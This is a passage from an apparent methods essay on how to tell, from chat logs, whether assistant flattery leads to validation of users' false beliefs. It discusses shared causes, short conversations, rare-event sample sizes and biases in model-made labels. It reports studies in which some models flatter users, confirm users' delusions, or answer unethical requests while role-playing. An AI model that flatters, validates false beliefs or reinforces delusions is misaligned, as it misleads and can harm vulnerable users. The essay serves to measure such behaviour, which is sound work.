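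A log that mixes warm and ordinary models would resemble the example with the constant trait, but with a smaller gap. Suppose half the conversations use a warm model that flatters in 60% of its turns and validates in 31%, and the other half use an ordinary model that flatters in 20% and validates in 20%. The 11-point difference in validation matches the experiment, but the other rates are invented. Validation would then follow 28% of flattering turns and 24% of other turns. If a real log showed a gap as wide as 36% to 19%, warmth training alone would be unlikely to explain it.

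Warmth from training lasts for the whole conversation, so the shuffle can account for it. The shuffle can also account for a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) if the prompt doesn't change. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth in a system prompt also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than training did.

The user's beliefs and distress can change much faster. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations in which a user's distress grew in stages. Each persona appeared in two versions, one with distress alone and one with the same distress tied to a delusion. In the delusional version, the four open models confirmed the delusion to some degree in 41% to 61% of their turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5%. With distress alone, every model stayed below 6%.

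In the delusional version of these conversations, 73% to 81% of the open models' turns that validated the user's emotions also confirmed a delusion or enabled harm. In the version with distress alone, 28% to 38% did. The difference came from what the user brought to the conversation, so this is good evidence that user content can make emotional support and harmful agreement appear together.

The timing of distress can also create an order. In one version of the simulation, the user moved to a new stage every four turns, whatever the assistant said. The open models became much more likely to refer a user without delusions to help once the user mentioned self-harm or harming others. Any behaviour that responded to milder distress would therefore tend to come before this referral. An analyst who had labels only for the assistant's turns might conclude that the earlier behaviour led to the referral,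 although the script set the timing of both.

Aquilina and colleagues also suggest a cascade, though they present the mechanism only as a hypothesis. In delusional conversations, the longer a model kept accepting the user's premises, the less often it directed the user towards help (a correlation of −0.44). They call this build-up "narrative debt". However, the strongest predictor of failure was which model was used. If the models that accept every premise also rarely suggest help, a comparison across models would show this correlation without any build-up.

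Persona drift is a possible common cause that may change with every message. When Lu and colleagues analysed what moved models away from their default persona, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This resembles the second invented log, where each message sets the state afresh.

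The drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told a model to play a broker of inside information, and it answered unethical requests. After several ordinary questions about investing, its internal activity returned to the default range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. A single base rate would therefore fit the conversation poorly both before and after those questions.

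The researchers also replayed a conversation in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions about machine consciousness. They used the same user messages but kept the model's internal activity within its normal range, and the model no longer reinforced the delusions. This supports persona as a cause of V. But the restriction applied to every reply, so the model's earlier replies also changed, and those changes could explain part of the improvement. The study also used simulated users or researchers acting as users, and its three models were not among the most capable.

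Long conversations may settle into a stable pattern, or attractor state, which could then produce several behaviours. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes 20-turn debates between copies of the same model on 20 controversial topics. The conversations ended with a style and content typical of that model, whatever the topic and even when no sides were assigned. When different models were paired, some changed much more than others. Claude Haiku's partners, for instance, shifted towards its style.

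The paper also describes a case with a regular order. When Anthropic had copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, more than 90% of the conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly intensifies the other's tendencies. If that is right, each stage helps produce the next, and the attractor results from a cascade. But these studies involve models talking to models, and a human user may keep a conversation from settling in this way.

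### Partial remedies

An analyst can narrow down the explanations without an experiment. Comparing turns within the same conversation, using the shuffle or a separate base rate for each conversation, removes constant differences between models, users and system prompts. Matching turns by position also removes changes that follow a fixed schedule, such as the stages of distress in the simulations. It doesn't remove the effect of the user's mood in the second invented log, because that mood changes at random.

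Adjusting for what the user wrote does help in that case. If the analyst records whether the message before each flattering turn was excited, the gap disappears, because V has a 40% chance after excited messages and a 5% chance after calm ones, with or without flattery. But the labels have to be accurate. If only 80% of them were right, V would still be more likely after flattery than without it, both among messages labelled excited (39% against 30%) and among those labelled calm (28% against 10%).

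Researchers who study friends rarely have enough data for this adjustment. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) notes that listing every relevant trait is hard and collecting the data is expensive. It also distinguishes homophily from environmental confounding, in which friends share surroundings that affect them both. Analysts of chat logs have an advantage because a user's mood can affect the model only through the text and other inputs it receives. The transcript therefore still contains much of what the labels miss, although the log may omit the system prompt, stored memories or the model's version.

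According to Shalizi and Thomas, it would be enough to record either everything that ties people together or all their traits that affect the outcome. For chatbots, the analyst would need to record all the shared causes of A or all the shared causes of V, which may be easier than recording the whole hidden state. As with the Granger test, adjusting for user messages between A and V could hide a cascade through the user, so the analyst should first adjust only for messages written before A.

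Another check is to reverse the supposed direction of influence. *Identification and measurement of social influence and correlation* (Mahdian, Shanmugasundaram and Anagnostopoulos, 2013) describes a version for social networks that compares the correlation before and after reversing the links between users. *Spatiotemporal network structure among “friends of friends” reveals contagious disease process* applies the idea to infections in birds kept in enclosures. The researchers tested whether one bird's infection predicted another's when the timing of their contacts ruled out transmission in that direction. If it did, the birds probably shared something else, such as their species or surroundings.

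For a chat log, the analyst would check whether later flattery statistically predicts earlier validation. A strong result points to a shared cause or to influence from V to A. A null result rules out a constant trait of any strength, but the second log passes this test perfectly.

A control behaviour, one that the hidden state might produce but that A could not plausibly affect, can reveal some of the remaining cases. For example, an apology is unlikely to make an assistant use bulleted lists. If apologies predict later lists as strongly as they predict later over-refusals, the reason may be that the log mixes older and newer models that behave differently.

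Shalizi and Thomas mention a version by Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis that uses a control on the side of the cause, a third person who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but can't influence him. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than the third person's does, the excess is presumably influence. The method depends on the two being equally similar to Ian, so with chatbots the hidden state would have to affect the control behaviour as strongly as it affects V, and with the same delay. Every control is also somewhat doubtful, because any earlier text can in principle affect a model's later output.

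The table combines these checks. No pattern in it leaves a cascade as the only explanation, so experiments that change the earlier turn are necessary.

| Observed pattern | Explanations still standing |
|---|---|
| V is more common after A than in the log as a whole | Cascade, constant trait, changing hidden state, lateness |
| A and V predict each other equally well, and counts match the shuffled log | Constant trait; a cascade too weak to detect |
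| "A then V" exceeds both "V then A" and the shuffled count | Cascade; hidden state that affects A first; constant trait with effects at different stages; lateness |
| The same excess remains after matching on position | Cascade; hidden state that changes at unpredictable times |
| The excess disappears after adjusting for user messages before A | Common cause visible in those messages; a cascade too weak to detect |
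| The excess disappears only after adjusting for user messages between A and V | Cascade through the user; a change in the user that A did not cause |
| A predicts a control behaviour as well as it predicts V | Common cause; a cascade that unexpectedly affects both |
| A predicts V better than it predicts the control | Cascade; hidden state that affects V more strongly than the control |

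## How much can short conversations and rare behaviours tell?

One behaviour can follow another only if the conversation has at least two assistant turns, and many conversations don't. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly, and compared them with six existing datasets, including the chat logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They appear to count a prompt and its reply as one exchange, so their average conversation lengths are close to the average number of assistant turns.

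A conversation with n assistant turns has n − 1 pairs of consecutive assistant turns, so the number of pairs in a log is the number of assistant turns minus the number of conversations.

| Log | Conversations | Average assistant turns | Median | Pairs per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3,199,860 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 4.62 | 2 | 3.62 |

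At least half of the conversations in the two older logs have no pairs, and at least half of those in ShareChat have one or none. A Granger test with three lags needs four assistant turns to make one prediction. Most of the pairs come from a minority of long conversations. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of ShareChat's conversations but 85% of its pairs. Perplexity, whose users mostly ask only one question, accounts for 12% of the conversations and 1.4% of the pairs.

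With so few turns, one can average over each conversation instead, but this discards the order of the turns. Yan and colleagues found that the average toxicity of users' messages was correlated with that of the chatbot's replies (0.45 to 0.66, depending on the platform and the detector). They write that more toxic users "elicit" more toxic replies, but the same correlation could come from chatbots provoking users, or from topics that make both more toxic.

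### A null result from nineteen messages

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) ran Granger tests on each conversation separately. They simulated 2,000 dialogues in which language models played a prison guard and a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Two of the five models kept mixing up the roles, so the researchers analysed the 1,200 dialogues from the other three. In each dialogue the guard wrote ten messages and the prisoner nine, and software scored every message for toxicity, harassment and violence.

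The tests used a single lag and ran in both directions, from guard to prisoner and from prisoner to guard. In every scenario, the result was significant in at most 25% of the dialogues. The paper concluded that there was "no predictive interplay between the agents" and that antisocial behaviour came mainly from the agents' assigned personalities.

The null result is weak because the test had very little chance of finding an influence. Only eight of the prisoner's nine messages have an earlier one to predict them from. The model estimates three numbers (an intercept and a coefficient for each agent's previous score), which leaves five degrees of freedom. The relevant measure is the partial correlation, which here means the correlation between the guard's previous score and the prisoner's next one after accounting for the prisoner's own previous score. With five degrees of freedom, the critical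 value of the t statistic is 2.57, so the partial correlation must exceed

2.57 / √(2.57² + 5) ≈ 0.75

to reach the 5% level. If the true value were 0.5, which would be a strong influence, the test would detect it in only about one dialogue in five. An influence of that strength in every dialogue would therefore be compatible with the reported maximum of 25%.

The data preparation probably weakened the test further. Campedelli and colleagues checked whether each series of scores was stationary and, where it wasn't, differenced it by replacing the scores with the changes from one message to the next. With only nine or ten points, such checks rarely identify a stationary series correctly, so the researchers may have differenced many series that didn't need it. Differencing removes another observation and raises the required partial correlation to 0.81.

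Timing is another problem. The guard speaks first in each round, so the prisoner's third message answers the guard's third. If the researchers lined up the two series by round, as their numbering of the messages suggests, a one-lag test would relate the prisoner's third message to the guard's second and leave out the message the prisoner was answering.

Combining the dialogues would have made much better use of them than testing each one separately. After removing those with mixed-up roles, the researchers had 993 dialogues from the three models. If neither agent influenced the other, about 50 tests in a given direction would be significant by chance, and even 64, or 6.4% of the dialogues, would be hard to explain by chance. This assumes that the test's error rate is really 5%, which is doubtful with eight observations.

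The experiment does provide good evidence about the effect of personality, because the researchers assigned it, so no hidden trait of a user could have produced the differences they found. Compared with a guard whose personality they left blank, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages in a dialogue by 25 percentage points, and a respectful one lowered it by 12.

The same experiment also suggests that the agents did influence each other. An abusive guard made the prisoner more toxic too, and by more than the prisoner's own rebellious personality did. Neither agent could see the other's personality instructions, so the guard's personality could affect the prisoner only through what the guard wrote. The turn-by-turn test would miss such an effect if the guard were about equally abusive throughout, because the effect would then be part of the model's intercept. Where antisocial behaviour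 was consistently present, it mostly stayed level, or peaked early and then declined.

The published version, by Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2025), added GPT-4.1 and kept 1,600 of 2,400 dialogues. *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an article from FBK, the institute where several of the researchers work, repeats the finding of no action and reaction. It lists the short conversations as a limitation, but only for studying group dynamics and long-term behaviour.

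### How rarely two rare behaviours meet

Toxicity scores have a value for every message, but yes-or-no labels for rare behaviours are mostly "no", so they leave even less to analyse. Rates of a few per cent are realistic. In ShareChat, for example, one detector flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' replies as toxic and another flagged 1.6%.

Suppose flattery (A) occurs in 2% of assistant turns and validation of a false belief (V) in 1%, independently, and every conversation has five assistant turns. Ten thousand conversations then contain 40,000 consecutive pairs, and chance alone puts A in the first turn and V in the second in

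40,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 8

of them. A million conversations would contain 800. The table shows how large a true increase in V after A each sample could detect, if the analyst tests at the 5% level and wants to find a real effect four times out of five.

| Conversations | A-then-V pairs by chance | Pairs needed for significance | Smallest increase reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 4 | about 7 times |
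| 10,000 | 8 | 15 | about 2.3 times |
| 100,000 | 80 | about 99 | about 1.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | about 856 | about 1.1 times |

With ten thousand conversations, an analyst would detect a true doubling only 63% of the time and a 50% increase 23% of the time. So finding no significant link in a log of that size rules out very little. If both behaviours occurred in 0.1% of turns, even a million conversations would contain only four such pairs by chance.

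The real logs are less informative than their size suggests. At the same rates, all of WildChat would contain about 390 A-then-V pairs by chance, LMSYS-Chat-1M about 200 and ShareChat about 100. ShareChat would contain more than a quarter as many pairs as WildChat with less than a twentieth as many conversations.

Comparing first appearances leaves even fewer cases. Among the 10,000 conversations, about 47 would contain both behaviours, and in about nine of these both would first appear in the same turn. One behaviour would appear before the other in the remaining 38. A would have to come first in at least 26 of them (68%) before the analyst could rule out that either order is equally likely.

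### Two biases in short sequences

More conversations reduce random error, but short sequences also produce errors that don't shrink as the log grows. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, describe one that arises when someone calculates a percentage for each sequence and then averages the percentages. In their simplest case, someone flips a fair coin three times and records only the flips that come straight after heads.

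| Sequence | Flips recorded | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average of the six shares is 5/12, or 42%, even though the flips are independent. This is too low because heads cluster in the last two sequences, which have two recorded flips each but get the same weight as a sequence with one. Adding up the flips instead gives four heads out of eight, the correct 50%.

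This bias is smaller in longer sequences but larger after longer streaks. In 100 flips, the average share of heads after five heads in a row is about 35%. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky concluded from such averages that basketball players don't have hot streaks. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the averages and found significant evidence of streaks in the same data. Small samples also make estimates imprecise, and *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) aims to measure the uncertainty of the evidence from such shooting experiments.

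Suppose conversations have three assistant turns and V occurs independently in 10% of turns. The share of V after V, averaged across conversations, is then 7.6% rather than 10%. Averaging this way could therefore hide a real tendency for validation to repeat. The share of V after A has the same bias if the assistant often flatters and validates in the same reply, because many turns with A then also contain V.

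The other bias, which the economist Stephen Nickell analysed in 1981, appears when a regression gives each conversation its own base rate. This is otherwise a good way to account for a constant trait, but the regression estimates the base rate from the same few turns it predicts. If V occurs in one of five turns, the conversation's average is 20%, so that turn is above the average and the other four are below it. V therefore seems to make further V less likely.

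When turns are independent, the true effect of V on the next V is zero, but a linear model with one lag estimates it as −1 divided by the number of pairs of consecutive assistant turns in each conversation. That is −0.25 with five assistant turns and −0.05 with 21. Adding conversations shrinks the standard error without reducing this bias, so the false effect looks certain in a large log.

*Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) shows that this bias can arise even when the model leaves out the outcome's past values. It can also arise here without V's past in the model if V affects later flattery, or if the two tend to occur in the same reply. When the links between them are positive, the analyst will usually underestimate the effect of A. In economics, the same bias often makes the aftermath of financial crises look milder than it was.

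*xtlp* (2026), which describes software for such models, warns that ignoring the bias produces far more false positives than the nominal error rate. It recommends the split-panel jackknife, which estimates the effect from the full series and from each half, then subtracts the average of the two halves from twice the full estimate. Five independent assistant turns have four pairs and a bias of −0.25. Each half has two pairs and a bias of −0.5, so the correction gives

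2 × (−0.25) − (−0.5) = 0

The cancellation is only approximate when there is a real effect, and it fails if behaviour changes between the halves. When the behaviours are rare, most halves contain neither A nor V.

Comparing the real conversations with within-conversation shuffles avoids both biases, because the shuffled conversations are equally short and so have the same distortion. The Nickell bias complicates the earlier suggestion of giving each conversation its own base rate in the model by Mehta and colleagues, because the chatbot's estimated influence on itself would then fall somewhat even if all of that influence were real.

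### When the behaviour changes the length of the conversation

So far the conversations have had a fixed length, but users decide when to stop, and the assistant's behaviour may affect that decision. For example, Moore and colleagues found that conversations ran longer after romantic messages.

In an invented example, V has a 10% chance of occurring in each assistant turn, with or without earlier flattery. Users who receive flattery stay for six more assistant turns, and other users stay for three. The chance of at least one later V is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, after flattery and 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, otherwise. The rate of V per turn is therefore the same in both groups, even though conversations with flattery are much more likely to contain a later V. If flattery keeps people talking, preventing it would make V rarer per conversation, so this is a cascade through conversation length. But if people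 who like the chatbot both attract flattery and stay longer, preventing the flattery would not change how often V occurs.

Comparing only the next turn can also mislead, because flattery may change which users continue the conversation. Suppose half of the users are believers, whose next assistant turn contains V 20% of the time, and half are sceptics, whose next assistant turn contains V 2% of the time. Flattery occurs at random and never affects V, but 80% of the sceptics who receive it find it off-putting and leave.

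| | With flattery | Without flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Users who began | 100 | 100 |
| Believers remaining | 50 | 50 |
| Sceptics remaining | 10 | 50 |
| Cases of V in the next turn | 10.2 | 11 |
| Share of remaining conversations with V | 17% | 11% |

V appears to be 50% more common after flattery, although the total number of cases is slightly lower. The analyst can correct for this if the log contains something that separates believers from sceptics, such as their earlier messages. Otherwise, the missing turns are a form of hidden data.

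The way conversations end can also create an order by itself. If over-refusals often make users give up, the refusals will cluster in the last assistant turn, and apologies, like every other behaviour, will seem to lead to them. The shuffle makes this worse because it moves the refusals to earlier turns, so their real position looks unusual by comparison. A control behaviour that also seems to lead to over-refusals would reveal the mistake.

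Researchers often keep only long conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) took 1,000 dialogues from sources including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user needed at least four turns for one coherent task. This filter makes sense for judging how well simulated users imitate real ones over several turns, but in a study of the order of behaviours it would remove sceptical users who left after the chatbot flattered them. It is safer to include every conversation up to the point where it stopped, and to report how often each behaviour came last.

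### Pooling, users and longer histories

Fitting one model to all the conversations gives the most power if A has a similar effect everywhere. The analyst can instead test each conversation separately and combine the statistics. The Dumitrescu–Hurlin test does this for Granger causality, and *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* calls it the most popular such test for panel data. Its null hypothesis is that A doesn't predict V in any conversation. Rejecting this implies that A predicts V in some conversations, though possibly only a few. The test suits the prison dialogues better than a log in which most conversations have too few turns for any test.

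A hierarchical model is a compromise between one base rate for everyone and a separate one for each conversation. It pulls unusual conversations towards the overall average, and pulls short ones most. Suppose the overall rate of V is 1% and counts as much as 50 turns of evidence. A conversation with one V in five turns has a raw rate of 20%, but the model would estimate

(1 + 0.01 × 50) / (5 + 50) = 2.7%

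This largely avoids the Nickell bias. However, the usual version assumes that a conversation's base rate of V is unrelated to how much flattery it contains, and a common cause would violate this assumption. Adding the conversation's overall share of flattering turns as a predictor helps, but that share is a crude measure when a conversation has only five turns.

Conversations by the same user also tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number from different users. If each user supplies m conversations whose results have a correlation of ρ, the analyst needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many conversations as if each came from a different user. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45. It is larger if a few users supply most of the conversations. Standard errors clustered by user account for this correlation when there are many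 users, but they are unreliable with only 19 users.

Following users across conversations gives longer sequences and helps to separate the explanations. A chatbot without a memory feature has no access to what it wrote in earlier conversations, so A can directly affect V only within the same conversation. If flattery on Monday predicts validation on Tuesday about as well as flattery earlier on Tuesday does, the link more likely comes from a lasting trait of the user or a change in what the user believes. If the link holds only within conversations, a constant trait of the user can't explain it, but a passing mood or topic still could.

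The public logs have limited data for this. LMSYS-Chat-1M averages 4.8 conversations per user and WildChat averages 1.7, while ShareChat gives the number of users only for Perplexity.

### A minimum sample size

Suppose an analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting that flattery doubles the rate of V in the next assistant turn, from 1% to 2%. The base rate without flattery is easy to estimate because there are so many such turns. The number of flattering turns needed is roughly

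n = [1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 980

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. With such small counts, the formula slightly underestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation suggests about 1,200.

| Requirement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering turns with a next turn | exact calculation | 1,200 |
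| Consecutive pairs, if 2% of turns flatter | 1,200 / 0.02 | 60,000 |
| Conversations with five assistant turns | 60,000 / 4 | 15,000 |
| Allowing for ten conversations per user | 15,000 × 1.45 | about 22,000 |
| Allowing for 756 tests instead of one | 22,000 × 2.7 | about 59,000 |

The last step applies the Bonferroni correction for all ordered pairs of 28 behaviours, which raises 1.96 in the formula to 3.99. An analyst who had decided in advance to test only flattery and validation would not need this correction and could stop at 22,000 conversations. If conversations had WildChat's average length, the number needed in the third row would rise from 15,000 to about 98,000.

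These figures assume a comparison of turns after flattery with all other turns, which doesn't remove the effect of a constant trait. The within-conversation shuffle needs about a third more conversations than the third row shows, because it can use only those that contain both behaviours. Detecting a 20% increase instead of a doubling takes about 21 times as much data.

Even searching all 756 pairs for a doubling requires labels for nearly 300,000 assistant turns. Few research groups could pay people to read that many, so a language model would have to do most of the labelling.

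## How do labelling errors distort the order?

When a language model labels a rare behaviour, its false labels can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose validation of a false belief (V) occurs in 1% of 300,000 assistant turns. If the model finds 80% of the real cases (its recall) and wrongly marks V in 2% of the other turns, it produces about 2,400 correct labels and 5,900 false ones.

Labelling mistakes that are equally likely everywhere weaken a pattern but don't create one. If flattery (A) doubles the true rate of V from 1% to 2%, the labelled rate rises only from 2.8% to 3.6%, and an analyst needs nearly four times as many flattering turns to detect the difference. Mistakes that depend on what came earlier in the conversation are worse, because they can create or reverse an order, and collecting more data doesn't remove them.

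### Labels that depend on earlier turns

A labelling model usually receives the preceding turns along with the one it has to label, because the label often depends on them. For example, "Right, you can stop watering now" endorses a false belief only because of what the user has just claimed about tomatoes. But if the preceding turns also contain flattery, the model may be more likely to label an ordinary reply as agreement, so that the labels for V depend partly on A.

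In an invented log, V occurs in 5% of assistant turns, with or without earlier flattery. The labeller's recall is always 80%, but it wrongly marks V in 6% of the turns after flattery and in 2% of the others. The labelled rates are:

after flattery: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 9.7%

otherwise: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9%

Validation appears 1.6 times as common after flattery, although flattery has no effect on it. A real cascade could give almost the same result. If flattery doubled the true rate of validation from 5% to 10% and false marks stayed at 2%, the labelled rates would be 9.8% after flattery and 5.9% otherwise, a ratio of about 1.7.

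The within-conversation shuffle doesn't detect this error, because the extra false labels come straight after the flattering turns. Comparing the two directions doesn't help either, because the leak makes V seem to follow A but not the reverse.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether labelling errors create a false link. If a tenth of the turns follow flattery, 97% of the labels are correct, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), is 0.69. Both figures would be the same if the labeller spread its false marks evenly, which would create no false link.

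*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports an error of this kind in 1.25 million news comments, labelled by both the model Claude Haiku 5.5 and crowd workers. Haiku wrongly labelled as toxic 12% of the harmless comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. Deeper replies address people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas the crowd workers' labels showed it falling by 0.12. In a 5% sample, changing "you" to "they" and making similar substitutions removed two thirds of the false rise.

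In a chat log, a bias like this would make a behaviour look more common late in the conversation. This specific bias may not appear in chat logs, because Haiku did not generally over-flag "you" in the chatbot dialogues that Yue and Vance tested.

Showing Haiku the comment each reply answered increased the false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, but it also weakened the apparent tendency of toxic comments to draw toxic replies. In a subset that people had labelled both with and without context, when Haiku labelled each reply alone, toxic comments were followed by toxic replies 1.46 times as often as civil ones were. When Haiku had the context, the ratio fell to 1.24. For the human raters, it rose from 2.48 without context to 3.36 with it. Haiku's ratio may have fallen partly because a rude reply looks milder next to another rude comment. Leakage from the earlier comment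 into the reply's label can therefore hide a real cascade as well as produce a false one.

### Behaviours that start faintly

A labeller may recognise a behaviour only once it is blatant, and so date it too late. Suppose an assistant responds to the claim about tomatoes with "You may have a point" in its second turn, obviously flatters the user in its third, and says "You can stop watering" in its fifth. A labeller that misses the mild validation in the second turn will date validation to the fifth, and so wrongly record that flattery came first.

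Suppose both behaviours, once they begin, continue in every assistant turn, and the labeller recognises flattery in 80% of those turns but validation in only 25%. If both begin in the same turn of a long conversation, flattery is labelled first 71% of the time and validation 6%; otherwise, both are first labelled in the same turn. If validation begins one turn earlier, flattery is still labelled first 53% of the time and validation 29%.

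If both behaviours occur throughout the conversation and recall is constant, the shuffle gives the right baseline. It gives the wrong one if validation grows more blatant and so becomes easier to recognise, because the V labels then cluster towards the end.

The codebook that Moore and colleagues used for the delusion logs could produce such delays. Their labelling model scored each message from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least 7 for a message to count, and the others required at least 9. If two behaviours grow at the same pace, the one with the higher cutoff will appear to start later.

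The codes for romantic interest also include role-play, whereas those for delusion exclude fiction. Mehta and colleagues mention conversations that seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into real belief. In such a conversation, romance can be labelled from the start, but delusion can't be labelled until the text no longer reads as fiction. Romance would then appear to lead to delusion even if the two had developed together.

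### Imperfect records of the past

A Granger test controls for V's own past, but only partly when the labels are noisy. In the earlier log of 1,000 pairs, flattery added almost nothing to the prediction once the analyst knew whether the first turn contained validation. Suppose the first-turn validation labels now have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, while all other labels remain correct.

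| First turn, as labelled | V next, if that turn had flattery | V next, if it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as validation | 38% | 25% |
| Not marked as validation | 7.2% | 4.0% |

With correct labels, the figures were 40% and 40% in the first row and 4.3% and 3.8% in the second. With the labelling errors, flattery seems useful in both rows because it helps to identify the labeller's mistakes. Missed validations make up 8% of the unmarked turns with flattery but 0.7% of those without it. With 1,000 pairs the false link would often not be statistically significant, but with 10,000 it would usually be clear.

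The same problem affects the main test by Mehta and colleagues, in which the chatbot's past endorsements of delusions improved predictions of the user's endorsements. The labels for users' past endorsements contained many errors, so the chatbot's messages may have improved the predictions partly by supplying information that those labels missed. It is unknown how much of the estimated influence comes from this.

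### Error rates in the delusion studies

Moore and colleagues checked 560 labels against the majority view of three human raters. Kappa was 0.566 overall, close to the agreement among the raters themselves (0.613 on a similar measure). It varied widely between codes, each of which they checked on 20 messages:

| Code | Model's positive labels that people confirmed | Real cases that the model found | Kappa |
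|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 9 of 12 | 9 of 11 | 0.49 |
| User endorses a delusion | 8 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot affirms the user | 15 of 18 | 15 of 15 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 11 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 5 of 14 | 5 of 5 | 0.25 |

For the last code, the text of the paper gives a kappa of only 0.08, which doesn't match the 0.25 in its appendix.

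Mehta and colleagues report the first two rows as precision (the share of positive labels that are correct) and recall. Precision was 0.75 for chatbots and 0.67 for users, and recall was 0.82 and 0.80. These figures are very uncertain. For example, the chatbot precision is based on 9 correct labels out of 12, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.95.

The recall figures are probably also too high, because the researchers chose half of the messages from those the model had already marked as positive. Across all codes, recall was 0.96 in the full sample but 0.76 in the randomly chosen half, where precision was 0.39.

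These rates don't show whether errors were more common after particular behaviours. The labelling model and the human raters both read the three messages before the one being labelled, so if context biased both in the same way, their labels would still have agreed. The prompt told the model to use earlier messages only to clarify meaning, but such instructions don't always work. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, the false rise grew.

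The labeller's context was also three messages long, the same as the window in which Moore and colleagues counted transitions. The labeller therefore had the earlier behaviour in view for every message in the window, so leakage could affect all of them. A sharp drop in the association from the third message to the fourth would be a warning sign, because there is no reason for a real influence to end there.

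Leakage is unlikely to explain the strong link between users' and chatbots' expressions of romantic interest, since the labels for the chatbots' expressions were mostly right. It could easily explain the much weaker link between users treating the chatbot as a person and the chatbot making false claims about its abilities, where most of the positive labels checked were wrong.

Mehta and colleagues used labels made with the same three-message context. If the speakers alternate, the labeller could see one earlier chatbot message when it labelled the next. Leakage from the earlier message into the next one's label could therefore inflate the chatbot's apparent influence on its next message, but not directly on those after it.

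### Two behaviours in one message

Labels for whole turns lose the order of behaviours within a reply. This must happen often in the delusion logs, because at the average rates of affirmation and endorsement (65% and 29%), 19% of the chatbots' messages would contain both even if the two were unrelated.

The instructions in the labelling prompt were to support each label with exact quotations. An analyst who has the transcripts could locate these quotations to see which behaviour came first within a message. But praise might come first only because the model tends to open its replies with it.

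One sentence can count as two behaviours. "What a brilliant insight!", in reply to a false claim, is both flattery and validation. The codebook by Moore and colleagues gives "You birthed the age of conscious emergence" as an example of both exaggerated significance and delusion. It also counts "I love you" as a claim to have feelings, so a declaration of love can count as both romantic interest and a claim of sentience. They found that both of these codes increased after a user's romantic message, but because the codes overlap, the two increases are partly the same result.

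A study of flattery and validation could reduce this double counting by requiring praise of the user for a flattery label and agreement with a specific claim for a validation label.

### Finding and correcting the errors

The simplest check for leakage is to label the turns again with the assistant's earlier replies removed. The analyst can keep the message containing the user's claim, because the labeller needs it to recognise validation. If the link between A and V disappears, leakage may have produced it.

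Removing the context doesn't make errors independent, however. Even when Haiku labelled comments one at a time, among replies that human raters had judged equally toxic, it was 1.11 times as likely to flag a reply if it had flagged the comment above. The two comments may have shared a style or subject that made Haiku mislabel them.

For more direct evidence, the analyst can replace the earlier, flattering turn with a neutral one, keep the later turn word for word, and ask for a new label. Any systematic change must come from the context. In the invented log, the swap would reduce false marks from 6% to 2%. Some labels change even when the context doesn't, as 2.4% of Haiku's did when Yue and Vance reran part of their data, so the analyst should mix the original and altered versions and label them in random order. Labelling each turn in a fresh session is also safer, because earlier messages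 can otherwise accumulate in the model's input, which *AMEL* (2026) examines.

To correct late recognition, people need to read whole conversations and record the first sign of each behaviour. They should make each decision before reading on, because someone who knows how a conversation ends may see hints of the ending throughout. For rare behaviours, people can also check every positive label, which removes false labels but doesn't find missed cases. When Moore and colleagues did this, they confirmed 69 of the 81 messages labelled as containing suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 labelled as containing violent thoughts.

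The analyst can also use a sample of human labels to correct the rates. The textbook formula is

true rate = (labelled rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This correction works only if the error rates are right for each group. In the invented log, using false-positive rates of 6% for turns after flattery and 2% for other turns gives the correct rate of 5% for both groups. But if a tenth of the turns follow flattery, the overall false-positive rate is 2.4%, and using it for both groups gives 9.4% and 4.5%. The correction then increases the false ratio from 1.6 to 2.1. In Yue and Vance's data, a correction of this kind more than doubled the false rise.

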